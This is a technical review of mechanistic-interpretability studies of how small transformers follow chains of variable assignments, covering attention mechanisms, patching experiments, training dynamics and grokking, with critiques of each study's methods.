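A line such as a>b means b = a. Each program has 150 lines, which extend four chains at random, so a chain has about 37 lines on average. A line's parent always comes before it. A chain can reuse a name once the program has moved on from it, so the model has to find the latest line that set a variable. At every variable, the model has to output the constant that the variable stands for, so each program provides 300 answers to learn from, for chains of every length from one hop up. Random guessing is right a quarter of the time.

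The author trained eight models, with two to five layers and one or two attention heads per layer. The author counts the line with the constant as zero hops, so the hop counts below are one higher than those in the post. These counts are approximate because the author read them off a graph.

| Layers | Accuracy, one head | Accuracy, two heads | Accuracy starts to fall after (two heads) | Accuracy reaches chance at (two heads) |
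|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.31% | 34.66% | 3 hops | 9 hops |
| 3 | 30.86% | 42.29% | 5 hops | 14 hops |
| 4 | 55.41% | 66.72% | about 11 hops | about 30 hops |
| 5 | 71.95% | 97.65% | low 20s | not given |

With two heads, each added layer roughly doubles the number of hops the model follows without error. A model that took one hop per layer couldn't follow twenty hops with five layers, so these models must combine hops in parallel. This conclusion doesn't depend on interpreting their attention.

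Attention maps from the five-layer, two-head model suggest how these transformers follow chains. The maps are for a program that the model answered perfectly, including a variable 44 hops from its constant. In layer 1, the left-hand variable of a line attends to the most recent earlier occurrence of the same name, which gives the distance back to its parent line. The right-hand variable attends to nearby punctuation, which marks it as the variable that the line sets. In layer 2, the left-hand variable attends to the left-hand token of its parent line. If that token is a constant, the line now has its answer. If not, it keeps copying in later layers from lines that have meanwhile moved closer to their constants. Once a line has its constant, it attends mostly to itself, so further layers don't change the result.

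This is close to pointer doubling, but the models do better than the plain version, which handles only eight hops with five layers. One reason, according to the author, is that when consecutive lines belong to the same chain, as in c>u; u>s; s>n, some of them attend directly to the first line of the run, which skips up to four hops. But only about a quarter of lines directly follow their parent when the program chooses among four chains at random, so this shortcut probably explains only part of the difference.

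To see which heads matter, the author replaced each head's output with its output on a different program. Replacing either head in layer 1 lowered accuracy to about 24%, which is chance level. In each later layer, one head mattered much more than the other. The test used a single program, and it shows that the heads are necessary but not what information they carry. Redirecting one line's pointer and following the effect through the layers would test the doubling account more directly.

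The models also received unequal amounts of training. Each ran for about eight days on the same type of GPU, but larger models train more slowly, so the two-layer, two-head model completed 889 recorded steps while the five-layer, two-head model completed only 279. The best model therefore had the least training, and the comparison probably understates how much extra layers help. The one-head results are harder to interpret because the five-layer model was still improving when training stopped, and the three-layer model scores below the two-layer model only because it suddenly became much worse late in its run.

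### One addition module for numbers and variables

The tasks so far mostly require a model to find a value, but a program usually also uses the value it finds. Exoo and colleagues trained a two-layer model to look up variables and add them. They mainly wanted to know whether it learns addition separately for numbers and for variables. Each sum contains two numbers, a number and a variable, or two variables.

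They left about 30% of the possible number pairs out of training in every form, so if 1+3 was missing, c+3 was also missing from any program where c is 1. They also kept certain variables out of certain positions in the sum. The trained model got 99.4% of the missing additions right and 99.6% of the sums with variables in new positions. Memorising separate answers for each form of a sum would not produce these results.

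The second attention layer brings the two numbers to the final token in nearly the same form whether the sum contains numbers or variables. If b is 3, for example, the vectors that enter the feed-forward network for b+4 and 3+4 are almost identical. To confirm that this network does the addition by itself, Exoo and colleagues removed the lookup and fed the network the vectors for each of the 3,481 pairs of numbers directly. It gave the right answer for 99.94% of the pairs.

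The model learned these parts separately. It could add plain numbers after about 5,000 training steps, before it could reliably look up variables. The lookup then appeared within about a hundred steps, and accuracy on sums with variables rose sharply. Until about step 16,000, the model still failed on sums with the variable b in a position left out of training. In a second training run, the model learned in the same order but at different times, and it had trouble with a different variable.

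For the model to handle sums of two variables, training also had to include at least about one such sum for every five sums of plain numbers. These sums require only one hop per variable, so the experiment doesn't show whether a transformer would reuse its addition module along a chain such as b = a+5, c = b+2. In such a chain, the result of one addition is an input to the next, so a single module in the last layer would not be enough.

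### What decides between the two methods

The training signal seems to affect how a model uses its layers. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their model only on the path to one goal, which the model reads last, and it mostly climbs one edge per layer. The divide-and-conquer models had to give an answer at every variable and learned to resolve all lines in parallel. A plausible reason is that these answers directly train the model to resolve every line, even those in distractor chains. The short chains near the start of the program also give the early layers easy examples, which fits the proof by Wang and colleagues that mixing short problems with long ones makes a doubling method learnable.

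But the signal can't be the only factor, because BERT and ALBERT trained on the same answers in LEGO and ALBERT came closer to one hop per layer. ALBERT repeats the same layer, which must do something useful on every pass. This favours a simple loop, although pointer doubling could also run as a loop.

The length of the chains relative to the number of layers probably matters too. Following one hop per layer is nearly enough for twelve clauses and twelve layers, but it is far too slow for chains of 37 lines and five layers, so training on such programs strongly favours a faster method. The same effect appears on a smaller scale in the tree model, which relies on its register tokens only when the goal is more than five edges away.

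The order of the text also limits what the model can attend to. At a line in the divide-and-conquer programs, it can always attend to the line's parent, but at an edge in the leaf-first trees it never can, because the parent comes later in the text.

These experiments differ in all of these respects at once, so none isolates the effect of the training signal. A direct test would use the same programs but train the divide-and-conquer models only on the answer to one query at the end. Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that such models might still work in parallel. Their model's programs end in a single query, yet patching traced the root value through the program lines.

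## A trained transformer that resolves variables: how its mechanism works

Wu and colleagues trained a transformer that answers more than 99.9% of new assignment programs correctly, then traced how the root value gets from its line to the answer. When that line is not the first in the program, the model usually copies the value from one line of the chain to the next and retrieves it at the query.

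### Programs designed against shortcuts

A program consists of sixteen assignments and a query, written `#z:` for the variable z. Variables are single lowercase letters and constants are single digits. Each assignment takes four tokens and the query takes three, so the model reads 67 tokens and must then output one digit. The queried variable is one, two, three or four hops from its constant, and the four cases are equally common.

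A generator writes each program from top to bottom. The first line always holds a constant because no variables precede it. Each later line holds a constant 30% of the time and otherwise refers to a variable defined above. This gives five or six constants per program on average, though balancing hop counts may shift this slightly.

When a line refers to a variable, the generator chooses which chain to extend, with probability proportional to the cube of the chain's length. For example, if a program has chains of one, two and three assignments, their weights are 1, 8 and 27, so the longest chain is extended 75% of the time. The generator picks the queried variable with the same weighting, and Wu and colleagues then discard programs until the four hop counts are balanced.

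The weighting is meant to produce long distractor chains. In early experiments with fewer distractors, shorter chains or a uniform choice of variables, models could score well with shortcuts, such as giving the constant at the start of the longest chain. As a side effect of the weighting, the root value of a long chain is often on line 1 or line 2, because chains that start early have the most time to grow.

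The model has the same basic design as GPT-2, with 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 37.8 million weights. It started from random weights and had never seen ordinary text or code. Training took about 105,000 steps, or fifteen passes through 450,000 programs. The test set contained 49,000 other programs.

During training, the model had to predict every next token of the program as well as the answer. Most of the program is random, but the cubic weighting makes it slightly predictable. A model that tracks chain lengths can predict better than chance which variable the next line will refer to. This gives some training benefit to working out how the lines connect before the query appears. Nobody has tested whether this matters, but training a model only on the answer would show it.

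### From the constant to the query

One program that Wu and colleagues examined contains the chain `b=8`, `q=b`, `z=q` and ends with the query `#z:`. They patched in a different root value at each combination of token position and layer, one at a time. With 67 positions and 12 layers, this takes about 800 runs for a single program.

Replacing a vector raises the probability of the new digit only if the vector holds the root value at that layer and a later layer reads it from there. Patching the 8 has no effect once every head that uses it has copied it, even though the 8 is still in the text. The results therefore show when the value arrives at a position and when later layers stop reading it from there.

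In this program, the effects appear at the right-hand tokens of the three lines and then at the z and the colon of the query. To check that this holds in general, Wu and colleagues averaged over many test programs and measured how often a patch makes the new digit the model's first choice. They also patched the outputs of single attention heads, to find out which of the 96 heads do the copying. A head's name gives its layer and then its number, so 6.5 is head 5 in layer 6. For a three-hop chain whose constant is not on the first two lines, the two sets of results fit together roughly like this:

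| Where the root value is | Layers where patching it has the most effect | Heads that bring it there |
|---|---|---|
| the 8 in b=8 | up to 6 | none, it starts here |
| the b in q=b | 7 and 8 | 6.5 and, less strongly, 7.7 |
| the q in z=q | 8 and 9 | mainly 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| the z in #z: | 10 | mainly 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| the colon | after 11 | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

The model resolves each variable at its own line, with a few extra steps. At the query variable z, it retrieves the 8 from the last line of the chain. Heads in layer 11 then copy the 8 to the next token, the colon, where the model gives its answer.

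Copying from line to line starts in layer 6. In the plain version of the method, one layer is enough to attach each variable's name to its line, and copying can start in the next. The names are in place by the time the vectors enter layer 6, but the experiments don't show what else the first five layers contribute. They might already be linking lines to each other. Changing the root value can't reveal such links, because they are the same in both runs. Jin and colleagues found this kind of early linking in Qwen3-8B, where the root value stays at its source until about layer 32 of 36, although information about which chain each line belongs to moves between lines much earlier.

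### One head for two hops

Head 8.3 helps with both the second and the third hop, which suggests that the model did not learn a separate procedure for each. A head applies the same weights at every position, so it can only help with both hops if the vectors it reads have a similar form in each. The 8 that has reached q=b must be represented much like the 8 that has reached z=q, and the head must find the right line by its variable name, whatever its place in the chain. Wu and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the representations. A more direct test would copy the vector from a line two hops from the constant to a line three hops from the constant in another program, and check whether later heads still read it correctly.

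Although different hops can share a head, the model can't apply that head repeatedly like a loop. Head 8.3 runs once, at all positions simultaneously. It can carry out a late second hop or an early third hop, but it can't use the result of one for the other. The next copy needs a head in a later layer, such as 9.4, which had to learn the operation separately. A longer chain therefore needs more layers with such heads, unless the model can also combine hops.

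The evidence for copying from line to line is good for chains of two and three hops but much weaker for four. In four-hop programs, patching works on the line with the constant and the line after it, but the signal disappears after that. Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker signal on later lines to the difficulty of tracking longer chains. But the model answers over 99.9% of test programs correctly, and a quarter of those have four hops, so the value must still reach the answer somehow.

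The value may take several routes at once. If the fourth line gets it partly from the third line and partly from the second, replacing the vector on only one of them leaves the old digit on the other, and the answer may not change. Replacing both would show whether this happens. The final tokens could also resolve part of the chain themselves, by moving from the queried variable to its parent and then reading the value from an earlier line. The later lines would then carry little of the value, and patching the root value would miss the moves from variable to variable. Changing which variable a single line refers to would reveal them.

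Averages for these programs may also be based on few cases. Long chains usually start on the first two lines, so four-hop programs with a later root value are rare.

### When the answer is on line 1

For chains of two to four hops that start on line 1, the finished model uses another route. In layer 1, it copies the constant directly from line 1 to the colon. Patching the colon's vector as it enters layer 2 changes the model's output in over 80% of programs with the answer on line 1. One-hop programs with the answer on line 1 are split between the two routes.

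In layer 1, the colon can't yet have information about where the queried chain starts, so the model probably copies the constant from line 1 in every program, and later layers replace it if the chain starts on another line. The model learned this shortcut early in training and kept it. Wu and colleagues describe the general mechanism as built on top of the shortcut and overriding it only when needed. Both mechanisms contribute to the high test accuracy. Long chains tend to start at the top of the program, so the shortcut handles many of the programs that look hardest.

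### Separate directions for names and numbers

Copying from line to line works only if a vector can hold a variable's name and its number without mixing them up. Wu and colleagues looked for both at the right-hand token of each line in the queried chain, using only programs whose answer is not on line 1.

They first reduced these vectors from 512 dimensions to 256 with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They then trained two linear classifiers on the reduced vectors, one to identify the constant on the right-hand side of the line and the other to identify the variable on the left, although both received only the vector at the right-hand token. A penalty on the classifiers' weights pushed most of them to zero, leaving ten directions for the constant and 26 for the variable.

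These are the numbers of digits and letters, as one would expect if each symbol had its own direction. But the strength of the penalty also affects how many directions remain, so the match may partly reflect the strength chosen.

Classifiers can pick up information that a model never uses, so Wu and colleagues also swapped the vector's components along these directions between programs, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. The vector at the 8 in b=8 contains both the number 8 and the name b. If we replace the components along the ten number directions with those from a program with b=3, the model should answer 3. If we instead replace those along the 26 name directions, the line should appear to define another variable, so a later search for b should no longer find it.

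Swapping the number directions had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping the name directions in 87.08%. The two sets together span at most 36 of 512 dimensions, so a small part of each vector holds most of the information used for a lookup. The failures suggest that some of the information lies outside these directions, particularly for names.

### What "addressable memory" means here

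In a conventional computer, every memory cell has an address, and a program can fetch a cell's content by giving its address, whatever that content is. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses its residual stream as addressable memory in a similar sense. Each program line acts as a cell. At the line's right-hand token, the name directions hold the address and the number directions hold the content.

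Names and numbers lie in different directions, so the head that resolves q=b can search by name and copy only the number, without needing separate weights for each digit.

This mechanism differs from a computer's memory in several ways. A computer's addresses are fixed, but the cell for b is line 3 in one program and line 11 in another, so the lookup is more like finding a word in a dictionary. Heads also add to a vector instead of overwriting it. The b on the line q=b starts out as a reference to b, and the 8 is added to that reference, which remains unless a later layer removes it. Finally, a cell can read only from cells above it, and the number of steps is limited because every read takes a layer.

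Patching and swapping show that the model reads and writes in this way on the chains that Wu and colleagues traced. They don't show that it could do so with any name, because all 26 letters in its vocabulary appeared as variables in training and the experiments never introduced a new one.

### No table of all the variables

A model could also dereference variables by keeping a running table of every variable's value. After line 3 of the program b=8, k=2, q=b, the table would contain b=8, k=2 and q=8. Wu and colleagues searched for such a table at the line breaks, where the model could update it after reading each line.

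They trained a linear probe for each layer to recover the whole table of 26 variables, each holding one of ten digits or no value yet. The best probe, at layer 6, was right for 30.87% of the variables that had a value and recovered the complete table 8.90% of the time. The layer 1 probe already reached 21.28% and 7.71% on these two measures, so the other layers add little.

Both numbers are less impressive than they look. Each of the sixteen assignments is followed by a line break, and after the first one the table has only one entry. If every line break counts equally, a probe that always got the table right after line 1 but never after later lines would score 6.25% on complete tables. A probe that assigned the constant from line 1 to every variable would also get many single variables right, because the cubic weighting puts many variables in the same chain.

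Wu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the model follows only the bindings it needs. The root value moves through program lines that come before the query, so the vectors on those lines can't depend on the query. If q=b receives an 8 when the query is z, it receives the same 8 when the query is a distractor. The heads that copy values along the queried chain should therefore do much the same on the other chains. The model can single out the relevant chain only at the end, when it matches the query variable to its line.

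So the model may well resolve most of the program, storing each value on its own line instead of in a single table. Probing the right-hand tokens of distractor lines for their root values in layers 8 and 9 would test this. The model may also resolve short chains less thoroughly, because the generator rarely queries them before the balancing step.

### New pairs and other program lengths

A model that had memorised facts such as "b can be 8" should fail on pairs it had never seen. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained another model without 10% of the 260 combinations of variables and numbers, and added those combinations to the test set. Its accuracy developed much as the original model's did and ended at about the same level.

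This fits the separate directions for names and numbers, since the model can then represent a new pair without needing a new direction. But Wu and colleagues don't say whether the exclusion also covers variables that get their number through a chain. If it covers only direct assignments such as b=8, the model could still have seen b with the value 8 in programs with a=8 and b=a. In their work on addition, Exoo and colleagues excluded combinations in every form, which is the stricter test.

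The second test used programs of 2 to 25 lines, whereas every training program had sixteen assignments. When the answer was on line 2 or later, accuracy stayed high across these lengths. When it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17.

The shortcut for line 1 probably fails because it depends on distance. The model uses rotary position embeddings, which let a head's attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. In a program with 16 assignments, the constant on line 1 is always 64 tokens before the final colon, so a head can find it by attending 64 tokens back. Each extra line adds four tokens. A head that attends about 64 tokens back would still find the constant in a program of 15 or 17 lines, but not in one of 8 or 25.

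The general mechanism finds lines by name, so it doesn't have this problem and should easily handle a short program with the answer on line 1. It is surprising that the model doesn't use it there. One explanation is that the model never learned to, because the shortcut gave the right answer for those programs throughout training. The model uses the general mechanism when the shortcut fails as it did in training, because the answer is on a later line, but not when the shortcut fails for a new reason.

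Most of these findings come from one training run. Wu and colleagues trained the model from five other random starting points, and accuracy developed similarly each time, but they traced the heads only in the original run. Models from other runs would probably use different heads and may also divide the computation between layers differently.

### Chains of thirteen hops

Wu and colleagues tested the model on chains of up to thirteen hops, although its training questions had never required more than four. In their main description, accuracy stays high at every length as long as the answer is not on line 1. According to their graph's caption, accuracy stays high only when the answer is on neither line 1 nor line 2, and otherwise falls as chains get longer. They take the result as evidence of a systematic mechanism that isn't limited to the training lengths.

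The traced mechanism doesn't explain how the model could follow thirteen hops. Copying takes place mainly in layers 6 to 9, at one line per layer or slightly slower, which is about right for four hops. Even if all twelve layers took part, copying one line per layer would stop at eleven hops, because the first layer has to attach the names. A model that really follows thirteen must combine hops. Pointer doubling would need only six layers for that, but training on chains of up to four hops doesn't reward learning the later doubling steps. A jump from four hops to thirteen is also surprising given the LEGO experiments, in which a BERT trained on chains of six variables barely beat chance on the seventh.

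The test programs may have been easier than their hop counts suggest. Wu and colleagues don't give the programs' length, but if they had sixteen assignments, as in training, a thirteen-hop chain leaves only three lines for everything else. If the root value isn't on line 1, it must then be on line 2, 3 or 4. Line 1 always holds a wrong constant, and the other two lines outside the chain can add at most two more. A blind guess among the constants would therefore be right between a quarter and half of the time, compared with about a fifth in an ordinary program.

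Distractor chains would also be too short to stop a model from answering with the root value of the longest chain, which was the purpose of the cubic weighting. In these programs the longest chain is always the correct one, with thirteen of the sixteen lines. If the copying heads resolved only the first few lines of the chain, and the query then read a mixture of many lines instead of only its own, most of what it read would still come from the correct chain. With so few competing lines, a weak signal could be enough to produce the right answer.

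The order of the lines helps too. At most two lines from outside the chain fit after the root value, so at least ten of the twelve links connect neighbouring lines. A head could follow these links by position, since the parent is the line above. The five-layer model in *More Layers Unlock 2n Transformer Context Depth with Divide and Conquer* learned an even faster method, skipping several lines at once in a run of neighbouring chain lines. If this model learned to do the same, it could cover thirteen hops in a program like this and still fail when the chain is mixed evenly with another.

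Longer test programs would weaken these objections. In a 25-line program, the longest in Wu and colleagues' length test, a thirteen-hop chain leaves twelve lines for distractors. Without tests at that length, the result shows that the model's answers stay accurate as chains grow, but not that the model follows all thirteen links.

A simple behavioural test could show whether a model follows every link in a chain. A generator could randomly interleave the lines of two separate chains of thirteen assignments, which together use all 26 letters as variable names. Guessing between the two root values would be right half the time, the chains would be equally long, and only about half of the links would connect neighbouring lines. The experimenter could also change one line halfway down the queried chain so that it refers to the other chain. A model that follows every link would switch to the other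 root value, while a model that relies on an overall impression of the program would often keep its old answer.

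## How the mechanism forms during training

Wu and colleagues saved checkpoints of their model during its 105,400 training steps and tested them along with the finished model. Between steps 1,200 and 14,000, the model answers more than half of the test programs correctly but seems to follow hardly any chains. Readers can compare the checkpoints on an interactive site the team built.

### Three levels of accuracy

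| Phase | Training steps | Test accuracy | How the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 800 | about 12% | with some digit |
| 2 | 1,200 to 14,000 | 56%, after a sharp jump | with the constant from line 1 or line 2 |
| 3 | 34,000 to 105,400 | from 56% to 99%, in the end above 99.9% | by following the chain |

The steps given in the paper's text leave two gaps. The first, from step 800 to step 1,200, probably covers the jump from 12% to 56%. The second, from step 14,000 to step 34,000, is almost a fifth of the run. The text places the jump from 56% to 99% in the phase starting at step 34,000, but the graphs mark step 14,000 as the start of that transition. Both can be right if accuracy begins to climb around step 14,000 and is still climbing at step 34,000. Step 14,000 would then be the end of the plateau, not the point at which the model can dereference.

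In phase 1, the model learns only that the answer is a digit. Its accuracy is 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing a digit at random. Picking one of the program's constants at random would be right nearly a fifth of the time, so the model is not yet copying digits from the program.

Wu and colleagues ran training six times from different random seeds. All six runs went through the same three phases, with similar transition points and slightly different speeds, so the phases don't depend on a particular set of starting weights. But all six runs used the same kind of programs, and the middle phase probably depends heavily on how those programs were generated.

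### Why it pays to answer with line 1

The chain that starts on line 1 continues on line 2 in 70% of programs, and on both lines 2 and 3 in 49%. If it continues on both and a second chain starts on line 4, the first chain has three assignments to the second's one. The cubic weighting then favours the first chain by 27 to 1, so if line 5 refers to a variable, it extends the first chain 96% of the time. Queries are also more likely to be about long chains, so always answering with the constant from line 1 is right far more often than guessing.

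In phase 2, accuracy is above 90% on programs whose answer is on line 1 and about 65% on those whose answer is on line 2. The model gives the constant from line 2 only if there is one. This rarely conflicts with answering from line 1, because when the answer is on line 1, line 2 usually continues the same chain and so has no constant. The overall accuracy of 56% suggests that the answer is on line 1 or 2 in more than half of the programs.

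In this phase, the model is less accurate on one-hop programs because the line that assigns a constant to the queried variable could be anywhere in the program. Long chains usually start near the top, so the model does best on the programs that should be hardest. Accuracy by chain length alone could therefore falsely suggest that the model is already good at following long chains.

In Guo and colleagues' two-hop task, each prompt mixes five chains at random, so position gives no such clue, and their three-layer model learned a different first strategy. After about 400 steps, the model had learned to pick one of the five chain ends, which is right a fifth of the time. In layer 2, the second item of each pair collects the names of all earlier first items. In layer 3, the final token averages over all the second items, each of which raises its own score and lowers the scores of the names it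 collected. An item in the middle of a chain occurs once as a first item and once as a second item, so the two effects cancel and only the chain ends keep a high score. Accuracy rose suddenly around step 800, when the model began to follow the chain.

### One shortcut survives and the other fades

To find out what replaces the shortcuts, Wu and colleagues repeated the root-value patching at each checkpoint. They tracked three effects known from the finished model. An effect at the final colon indicates a shortcut, one at the right-hand tokens indicates copying from line to line, and one at the query variable indicates the final lookup.

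When the answer is on line 1, patching the colon works throughout training, so the shortcut persists while the general mechanism develops. When the answer is on line 2, patching the colon works early in training but later stops working, and patching the right-hand tokens works instead. This change takes longer than in programs with the answer further down, perhaps because the line-2 shortcut already gets many of these programs right, leaving less error to learn from.

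Wu and colleagues don't explain why only one shortcut lasts. One possible reason is that line 1 always holds a constant at the same distance from the colon, so a head can copy it without checking anything. Line 2 often holds a variable, so a head would have to check for a constant before copying, and any constant it copies would compete with the one from line 1 at the same colon.

When the answer is on neither of the first two lines, the general mechanism appears first in one-hop programs. The effect at the right-hand token in layer 6 develops first, then the lookup in layer 10, and both are strong by step 60,000. The effects develop later for two hops, and later still and more weakly for three and four hops. The one-hop programs, which were behind in phase 2, are now ahead. One would expect this order if each hop builds on the one before.

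The directions for names and numbers also separate over this period. Wu and colleagues plotted the vectors entering layer 6 at steps 1,200, 17,600 and 105,400, and the clusters for different digits and letters were more distinct at each later step.

### How this differs from grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new problems long after a model has learned its training problems perfectly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of all pairs of numbers. They worked out the finished model's algorithm, which treats numbers as rotations around a circle, and then measured how much each checkpoint relied on it.

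The model memorised the training answers in the first 1,400 passes through the data. The general algorithm formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, but accuracy on new problems barely changed. It jumped only in a third phase, cleanup, when weight decay removed what the model had memorised. Weight decay shrinks all weights a little at every training step, so it favours solutions that work with small weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises an account in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, and weight decay helps the more efficient circuit replace the other.

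Wu and colleagues say their result adds nuance to this account, since their model keeps its early shortcut of answering with line 1. But that shortcut also differs from memorised sums, which are useless for new pairs, because it works as well on new programs as on old ones.

Weak weight decay may also explain why the line-1 shortcut survived. In the usual implementation, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. For Nanda and colleagues, this is 0.001 × 1, or 0.1% per step, so a weight that training no longer uses would fall to about 1% of its size during the 4,600 steps of cleanup. Wu and colleagues set both numbers to at most 0.0001, so the same weight would lose only about 0.05% of its size over their entire run, which is practically no cleanup. Retraining their model with stronger weight decay would show whether the shortcut disappears.

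Models can also move from a shortcut to a general method without weight decay, as Li and Webb (2026) show in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* Their models see three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and must complete the same pattern. To test for a general method, Li and Webb replaced the model's internal record of one pattern with that of the other and counted how often the answer changed to match. With a vocabulary of 500 tokens or more, it did so almost every time as soon as the model had learned the task. With 50 tokens, a 12-layer model reached 95% accuracy while the swap still had no such effect, and the effect appeared only after about 6.5 times as many training steps.

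Li and Webb also biased the training data so that each token appeared only as A or only as B. Accuracy on similar data stayed near its maximum, but the share of answers that changed fell from 98% to almost zero. Wu and colleagues' programs have a similar bias in the constant on line 1, so the shortcut probably reflects the generator more than transformers. But a model can solve the whole task using the bias in Li and Webb's data, whereas the line-1 shortcut fails on many programs, and those errors keep pushing the model to learn something better.

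The accuracy curve alone doesn't show which method a model has learned. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained looped models to answer two-hop questions about facts stored in their weights. In ordinary grokking, the models came to retrieve the intermediate fact in their middle layers. With a different mix of training questions, the accuracy curve also looked like grokking, but the models reached correct answers without going through the intermediate fact, and they were worse at combining new facts with old ones. They also found that a model that groks and one that learns quickly from more varied questions end up following the same internal path. Long training mostly brought rarely practised facts into this existing path.

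### Gradient starvation

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) offers a theory of why models learn links between variables so late. In code, tokens such as `=` and `;` are frequent and easy to predict. According to the theory, they dominate the early gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, and suppress the weaker signal for variable links.

Their first argument concerns curvature, which is how sharply the loss (the model's training error) rises as the weights move away from their best values. Near those values, the gradient in any direction is roughly the curvature times the remaining distance. If curvature is much higher in the directions that handle syntax, the gradient points mostly in those directions. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Zhao and Du found that a shift of the same size raised the loss by about 1.4 in syntax directions and by less than 0.2 in directions for variable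 links.

This measurement comes from a finished model, so it doesn't show the curvature early in training. The argument also doesn't establish starvation. In the simple approximation Zhao and Du use, plain gradient descent moves along each direction independently, so a large gradient for syntax doesn't slow progress on links. Links are slow to learn because their own curvature is low. High curvature elsewhere matters mainly because it limits the size of each training step.

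The second argument does involve direct competition, because the attention weights of a head must add up to 1. Suppose that a head should attend to the token that defines a variable. Let s_link be the score of this token, A_link its attention weight and L the loss. The gradient for the score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{\text{link}}}=A_{\text{link}}\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{\text{link}}}-\sum_k A_k\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_k}\Big)$$

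The bracket compares the effect of attending more to the correct token with the average effect over all tokens. However large this difference is, the formula multiplies it by the attention that the correct token already receives. If each derivative inside the bracket is at most C in size, the gradient is at most 2C·A_link. If a syntax token with score s_syn takes almost all the attention, then

$$A_{\text{link}}\approx e^{-(s_{\text{syn}}-s_{\text{link}})}$$

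A gap of 5 between the scores leaves 0.7% of the signal, and a gap of 10 leaves 0.005%. The head learns almost nothing about the link until its attention to the syntax token weakens.

The formula is correct, but the barrier doesn't exist at the start of training. A new model spreads its attention over all tokens, so the correct one in a 67-token program gets about 1.5%, which is enough to learn from. Only a head that has fixed its attention on syntax faces the exponential barrier, and a model with 96 heads can learn as long as a few haven't done so. Zhao and Du use such differences between heads to argue that the first head to learn a link reduces the remaining error so much that other heads never learn it. This would explain why only a few heads specialise in links.

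### The alignment ratio and the masking experiment

A head computes the score between a variable's use and its source as x_use^T W x_src, where the two x are the tokens' vectors and W combines the head's query and key weights. Zhao and Du describe the ideal link as a matrix M, the outer product of the typical vectors for a use and a source. Each training example pushes W towards the product of its own two vectors. The parts of the vectors that depend on context average out over many examples, and what remains is a push towards M. The alignment ratio measures how directly the gradient points that way:

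$$\rho=\frac{\langle \nabla_W L,\,M\rangle^2}{\|\nabla_W L\|^2\,\|M\|^2}$$

ρ is a squared cosine, so it is 0 if the gradient is orthogonal to the link and 1 if it points exactly along it. If the gradient is equal parts signal and random noise, ρ is about 0.5. Zhao and Du use two thresholds on ρ to define three phases. In the first phase ρ is near zero and syntax dominates, in the second ρ is intermediate and unstable, and in the third ρ is high and the head locks onto the link. They interpret grokking as the moment when ρ crosses the upper threshold. They don't give numerical values for the thresholds, so the theory predicts the order of the phases but not when they occur.

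Tests of the theory used small transformers trained on programs such as `LET v1 = 5; RETURN v1`. In one experiment, the gradients for variable names at the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, stayed low for a while and then surged. While they were low, they were about as large as those for syntax tokens, although the curvature argument predicts much larger gradients for syntax tokens.

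The main intervention masks the gradients for syntax tokens at the embeddings. A model trained this way learned faster than one trained without masking, and so did a model trained on programs without syntax tokens. A model with random noise added to the gradients for variable names learned more slowly. Zhao and Du saw a similar speed-up in a small natural-language task when they removed frequent function words.

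These results support the claim that syntax slows the learning of links, but they show less about how it does so. Masking at the embeddings fixes the vectors of the syntax tokens, but the query and key weights can still learn to attend strongly to them, so it doesn't remove the softmax barrier. Removing syntax tokens also makes the programs shorter, which could speed up learning on its own. The noise result is weak evidence, since noise in the gradients for variable names would slow learning on this task under almost any theory. All runs used a single random seed, and running a few more would take little compute at this size.

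### Checkpoints of Pythia

Pythia is a family of language models trained on ordinary text and code, with many public checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, Zhao and Du measured ρ at seven checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 143,000. ρ starts near zero, spikes at step 5,000, falls, and rises steadily from step 20,000. The spike is the only sign of an unstable middle phase, and with so few checkpoints it may come from a single measurement.

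It is also unclear whether the curve measures gradients or weights. The main text describes ρ as the alignment of the gradient with the link, but the appendix on this experiment defines it as the alignment of the weights, without the square. The gradient reflects what the model is currently learning, so its alignment should eventually fall once a head has learned the link and little error remains. The weights retain what the head has learned, so a rise that continues to the end of training suggests that the curve measures weights.

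The second experiment uses the larger Pythia-1.4B and short chains in code (`A = 42; B = A; C = B;`) and in prose ("The Alpha is the Bravo", and so on). Zhao and Du picked the head that attended most to the correct earlier token at step 143,000, then examined it at steps 1,000 and 20,000. In prose, each item attends to its predecessor at all three checkpoints, and by step 143,000 the head also attends strongly to the first item. In code, attention to the predecessor develops later and is weaker. Zhao and Du suggest this is because syntax competes more strongly in code and because Pythia was trained on less code than prose.

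The prose result fits the theory poorly. If syntax blocks links until about step 20,000, the head should not already link each item to its predecessor at step 1,000. The two experiments use models of different sizes, so this isn't a contradiction, but the rise of ρ and the appearance of links don't clearly coincide.

The theory also predicts that a model learns to attend to a variable's parent before it learns to attend directly to the root value, which fits the order in which links appear. A link to a parent follows the same pattern in every program, whereas any particular value occurs in only a few. Zhao and Du argue that the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of examples, so a pattern that occurs 100 times as often is 10 times as clear. In prose, the head attends to the predecessor first and to the start of the chain only later. But heads in trained language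 models often put spare attention on the first tokens of a text, which could produce the same pattern.

Attention maps show which tokens a head attends to, but not whether the answer depends on the information there. Zhao and Du did not patch or remove this head at the earlier checkpoints. A clear attention pattern also doesn't mean the model can follow a chain. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested pretrained models on a question that links one person's birth year to another's, with three people to choose from. No model reliably beat random guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, and Pythia-1.4B is far smaller.

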